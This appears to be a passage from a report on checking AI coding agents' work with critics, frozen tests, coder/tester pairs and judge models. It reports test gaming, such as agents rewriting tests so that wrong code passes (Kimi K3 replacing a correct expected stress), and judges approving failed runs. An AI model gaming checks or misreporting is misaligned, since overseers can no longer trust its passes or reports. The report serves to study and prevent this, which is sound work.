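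Other comparisons vary how much of the agent's record the critic sees. If a critic did well because it hadn't absorbed the agent's reasoning, showing it that reasoning should make it do worse. In three of four comparisons on the coding benchmarks, critics that saw the full record did better than critics that saw only the changes, and in the fourth they did worse. On the visual tasks, they did worse in both comparisons. So isolation from the agent's reasoning doesn't look like the main reason critics did well on code, though it may matter for visual work. However, all of these critics began a new session, and none had to defend its own work.

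The visual tasks provide some evidence that new observations help. Requiring the critic to look at the rendered result raised net preference from 21.2 to 23.8 points when the critic had the changes, and from 13.2 to 21.6 when it had the full record. The coding tasks were inconclusive. Asking the agent to run its work gained 1.9 points more than asking it to reread the work on Terminal-Bench, but one point less on SWE-bench Verified.

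A direct test gives little evidence that a fresh context alone helps a model find errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had a model check 30 pieces of its own work, containing 150 known errors, either in the session where it had produced the work or in a new one. In the original analysis, the new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, against 24.6% for the same session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed the data without a run of uncertain origin, and the scores became 28.6% and 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

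*More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) found that repeating that kind of review made it worse. One round worked best, and a second raised the number of false alarms by 62%. The result on Terminal-Bench was the opposite, perhaps because the critics there could run things. A critic that can only read has to come up with new comments on the same text.

To settle the question, researchers would need to use the same model as both agent and critic. They would test the critic in the agent's existing context and in a new one, with and without permission to execute anything, while keeping its prompt and the total budget fixed. They would then repeat the best version with a critic from another developer. The study has none of these controls, but one result is suggestive. The critic raised Qwen3.7-Max's Terminal-Bench score by 11 to 19 points even though both models come from the same family.

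### Tests written before the repair

A critic reviews the agent's work after it is done. A harness can also have something other than the agent define success before the work begins, as planners do when they write checks for their subtasks. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for bug fixes.

When an agent writes both a patch and its test, the two can share an error. Suppose a function fails when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this may fix the ordinary case and write a test that covers only that case, so the test passes. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because it may overlook empty lists again.

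In ExecCritic, a run goes as follows:

1. A test agent reads the bug report and the faulty code, and writes a test without seeing any attempted fix.
2. The harness runs the test on the faulty code. The test has to fail there, and the agent gets up to five tries at writing one that does.
3. The harness freezes the test.
4. A repair agent writes a patch. If the patch fails the test, the agent sees the output and can revise up to five times. It may change the source code but not the test.
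5. The loop ends when the patch passes. The repair agent may also submit a failing patch if it thinks the test is wrong.

One of the bugs is in Django, where the `real_apps` argument must have a particular type. The first patch checked the type only `if real_apps`. Python treats an empty list as false, so an empty list skipped the check. The frozen test used an empty list and failed. The repair agent correctly changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`.

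A test that fails on the faulty code may be failing for a reason unrelated to the bug. Tao and colleagues therefore measured how often a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix. The harness never used that result to choose tests. The table shows this rate beside the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model doing the repairs before and after it received special training.

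| Source of the tests | Valid tests | Solved, untrained repair agent | Solved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Same Qwen model, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Same Qwen model, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Separating test writing from repair made results worse when the test writer wrote poor tests. The untrained Qwen model wrote its tests in a separate context, with no patch of its own to bias them, but the repair agent still solved fewer tasks than it did alone. A wrong test can lead the agent to change a patch that was already correct. Tao and colleagues caution that their agents are independent only in what they see and what they may change, since both can misread the bug report in the same way.

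Of the full system's 11.4-point gain, 7.1 points come from training the repair agent and only 4.3 from adding the trained test writer, with extra computation that the baseline didn't get. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score by only 0.7 points, while the hidden tests raised it by 11.8. Those tasks usually require several behaviors, so the loop ends too soon when a test covers only one of them.

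### Why the agent shouldn't edit its own test

Freezing the test protects the meaning of a pass. Take the earlier test suite that passes 95% of working patches and 5% of broken ones, so that a pass multiplies the odds that a patch works by 19. Now let the agent respond to a failure, with probability $h$, by rewriting the test so that the patch passes. If $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the pass rates for working and broken patches, the likelihood ratio becomes

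$$\Lambda' = \frac{\beta + (1-\beta)h}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)h}.$$

With $h = 0.1$, the ratio falls from 19 to 6.6. If 70% of all patches work, the share of passing patches that are broken nearly triples, from 2.2% to 6.1%. An agent that always rewrites the test gets a ratio of 1, so its passes are no evidence that its patches work. An agent can do this without intending to cheat, because if it believes its code is correct, it will conclude that the test is wrong.

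In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 runs in which an agent submitted finite element code that failed the researchers' independent checks. Engineers use finite element analysis to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. In 12.0% of the runs, the agent had changed a test, or reinterpreted its result, to get rid of a discrepancy. Kimi K3, for instance, replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong answer. Language models classified the failures, so the percentage is approximate.

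Blocking edits wouldn't have caught the larger group (28.5%), in which the code and its test shared a mistake. In one such run, Kimi K3 misunderstood a material parameter and used the same misunderstanding to work out the expected results. The most common problem was that the agent had tested too little (73.1%). One run can have several of these faults, so the percentages overlap.

Anthropic's guidance to developers follows the same reasoning. For a bug fix, the developer has Claude write a test that reproduces the bug, confirms that it fails for the expected reason, and saves it before asking for the fix. A hook, a small program that the harness runs automatically, then blocks changes to test files. The guidance calls such a test "proof the bug is gone", but the ExecCritic figures show that this is too strong. Because a frozen test can be wrong, the agent needs a way to dispute it. Letting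 the agent submit its work with the failure visible, as ExecCritic does, seems better than letting it edit the test, because a person can see the disagreement.

### A coder and a tester

Hamdi and colleagues then tried separate agents for coding and testing. The tester works from the task description and receives only a compiled version of the program, so it can run the code but can't read the source. It keeps its tests from one version to the next and sends the coder written feedback with the names of the failed tests, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can approve a submission.

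On one task about stretching a rubber-like material, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the code and checked it against a case with a known solution. The error was only about $10^{-11}$, but when GPT-6 Astra, as the tester, tried other loads and meshes, seven of its 15 tests failed. After one correction, four still failed. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved the interior equally but didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had written by then and the independent evaluation.

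The researchers gave each arrangement five attempts at each of 17 tasks and estimated the chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed. The estimate was 88.8% with Astra coding and Fable testing, and 84.7% with the roles reversed. Writing the code in one go without running it, Astra scored 68.8% and Fable 79.4%.

That comparison favors the pairs because it adds a tester and the ability to run code at the same time. Hamdi and colleagues didn't test Astra or Fable as a single agent that could run its own code. For Claude Opus 5, running code alone raised the figure from 65.9% to as much as 78.8%, so much of the pairs' gain may come from running code rather than from the tester. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and want a comparison with equal computation.

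It is also unclear which model should be the tester. When the models only wrote tests, 82.6% of Astra's tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 49.9% of Fable's. But the pair with Fable as the tester submitted six wrong programs out of 85, compared with ten for the pair with Astra as the tester. That difference is small enough to be chance, but a tester that can run the program and ask further questions may also need different skills from one that writes a test without access to the program.

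### Judges that approve too easily

For many jobs, nobody can write a test. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) studies models that judge agents working in web browsers and desktop programs. In one task, a shopper wants the cheapest opaque case for an iPhone X. The agent searches for "iPhone X phone case", adds a result to the cart and stops, without sorting by price or checking whether the case is opaque. In the paper's example, a judge marks this a success and praises the agent for finding the least expensive case.

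This tendency, called *agreement bias*, appeared in every model tested on about 1,300 runs, including when the judge came from a different family than the agent. Voting didn't help much either. With one judge, it raised failure detection on the web tasks only from 47% to 48%, because when each verdict is wrong half the time, the majority is wrong about as often.

In their remedy, the judge first sees only the task and the opening screen, and writes down what doing the job properly would involve. For the phone case, that includes sorting by price. It then judges the run using that description. The table shows the effect on four judges, with the likelihood ratio of an approval in the last column.

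| Judge | Failed runs caught | Successful runs approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 96% → 90% | 1.5 → 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% | 1.6 → 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% | 2.1 → 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% | 3.9 → 6.5 |

The judges improve without any new evidence about the run, so they evidently had information they weren't using. Some of the runs they no longer approve may deserve rejection. For example, the benchmark's scripts pass an agent that happens to pick the cheapest item without comparing prices, while a stricter judge rejects it.

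Better verdicts also made agents more successful. An agent completed 45% of the web tasks with no judge, 46% with an ordinary judge commenting on its work, and 54% with the two-step judge. On a task where a robot arm had to assemble a stand and hang a wrench on it, the ordinary judge lowered the success rate from 24% to 16%, while the two-step judge raised it to 32%.

GPT-5 was much less lenient than the weaker models, so newer judges may be stricter still. But GPT-5 still approved 13% of failed runs after the remedy. Andrade and colleagues also found that the bias was worse when the agent was strong relative to its judge. In the phone-case task, a judge that could use the browser could also sort the results by price and look.

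### What the Claude Code team does

Anthropic's Claude Code team faces these choices daily, because Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. In November 2026, Osmani described three kinds of test that the team finds worth the effort. All three take their expected results from a source other than the agent's own reading of its code.

*End-to-end tests* operate the running product as a user would, and Osmani would choose them if a team could have only one kind of test. In an online shop, the test registers a customer, adds an item to the cart, checks out and checks that the confirmation page appears. If the payment form fails to load, a narrow test may report only that something timed out after 30 seconds. The end-to-end test shows that checkout failed with the "Place order" button still disabled, and includes a screenshot, which gives the agent somewhere to start debugging.

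*Property tests*, like the earlier one for usernames, use generated inputs to look for violations of a rule. Suppose one function saves a table as text with commas between the columns, and another reads it back. The rule is that reading a saved table returns the original. Sooner or later the generator produces an entry containing a comma, such as "Smith, Jane", and a function that doesn't handle such entries splits it into two columns. Because the generator chooses the inputs, the test relies less on the agent thinking of the right cases.

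Property tests are good at finding errors, but passing them is poor evidence that none remain. The finite-element agents often checked general properties, such as whether a matrix was symmetric, and in 70.3% of the failed runs they treated such checks as enough. Similarly, a save function and a read function that both use the same wrong format will pass the comma test.

Anthropic has built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, proposes properties the code should have, writes tests for them, and considers whether each failure is a real bug or a bad test. According to the developers of Hypothesis, the testing library it uses, the agent found real bugs in widely used packages including numpy and pandas.

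*Differential tests* can compare whole systems as well as two username patterns. A company rewriting its billing software could feed last month's orders to the old and new versions and investigate every invoice that differs. Osmani advises using random inputs or a sample of real traffic, ignoring irrelevant differences such as spacing, and keeping a list of intended changes. The method needs no written specification, so it is useful for old software that nobody fully understands. But it treats the old system's mistakes as correct, and it can't check features that the old system lacked.

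Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes how people on the team also chain checks together. One step looks for bugs, the next simplifies the change, and a third confirms that the product works end to end. This order fits the evidence that a reviewer should be able to run the code. Longer chains do use more tokens.

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) summarizes a team's review process, in which a fresh copy of Claude reads each change, several agents look for bugs, and others vote on what they find. The weakest point may be that one model does all the reviewing. Between June and September, merged changes more than doubled while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. That is encouraging, though the figures don't separate the effect of the review process from that of everything else that changed over those months.

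paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. The number is striking, but another pass by Claude might have found many of the same bugs, and paddo's logs have no such comparison. Andrade and colleagues' judges approved failed runs even when they came from a different family than the agent, so changing the model is no cure for leniency. It could still help with errors of the other sort, where the code and the review share a misunderstanding that another developer's model happens not to have.
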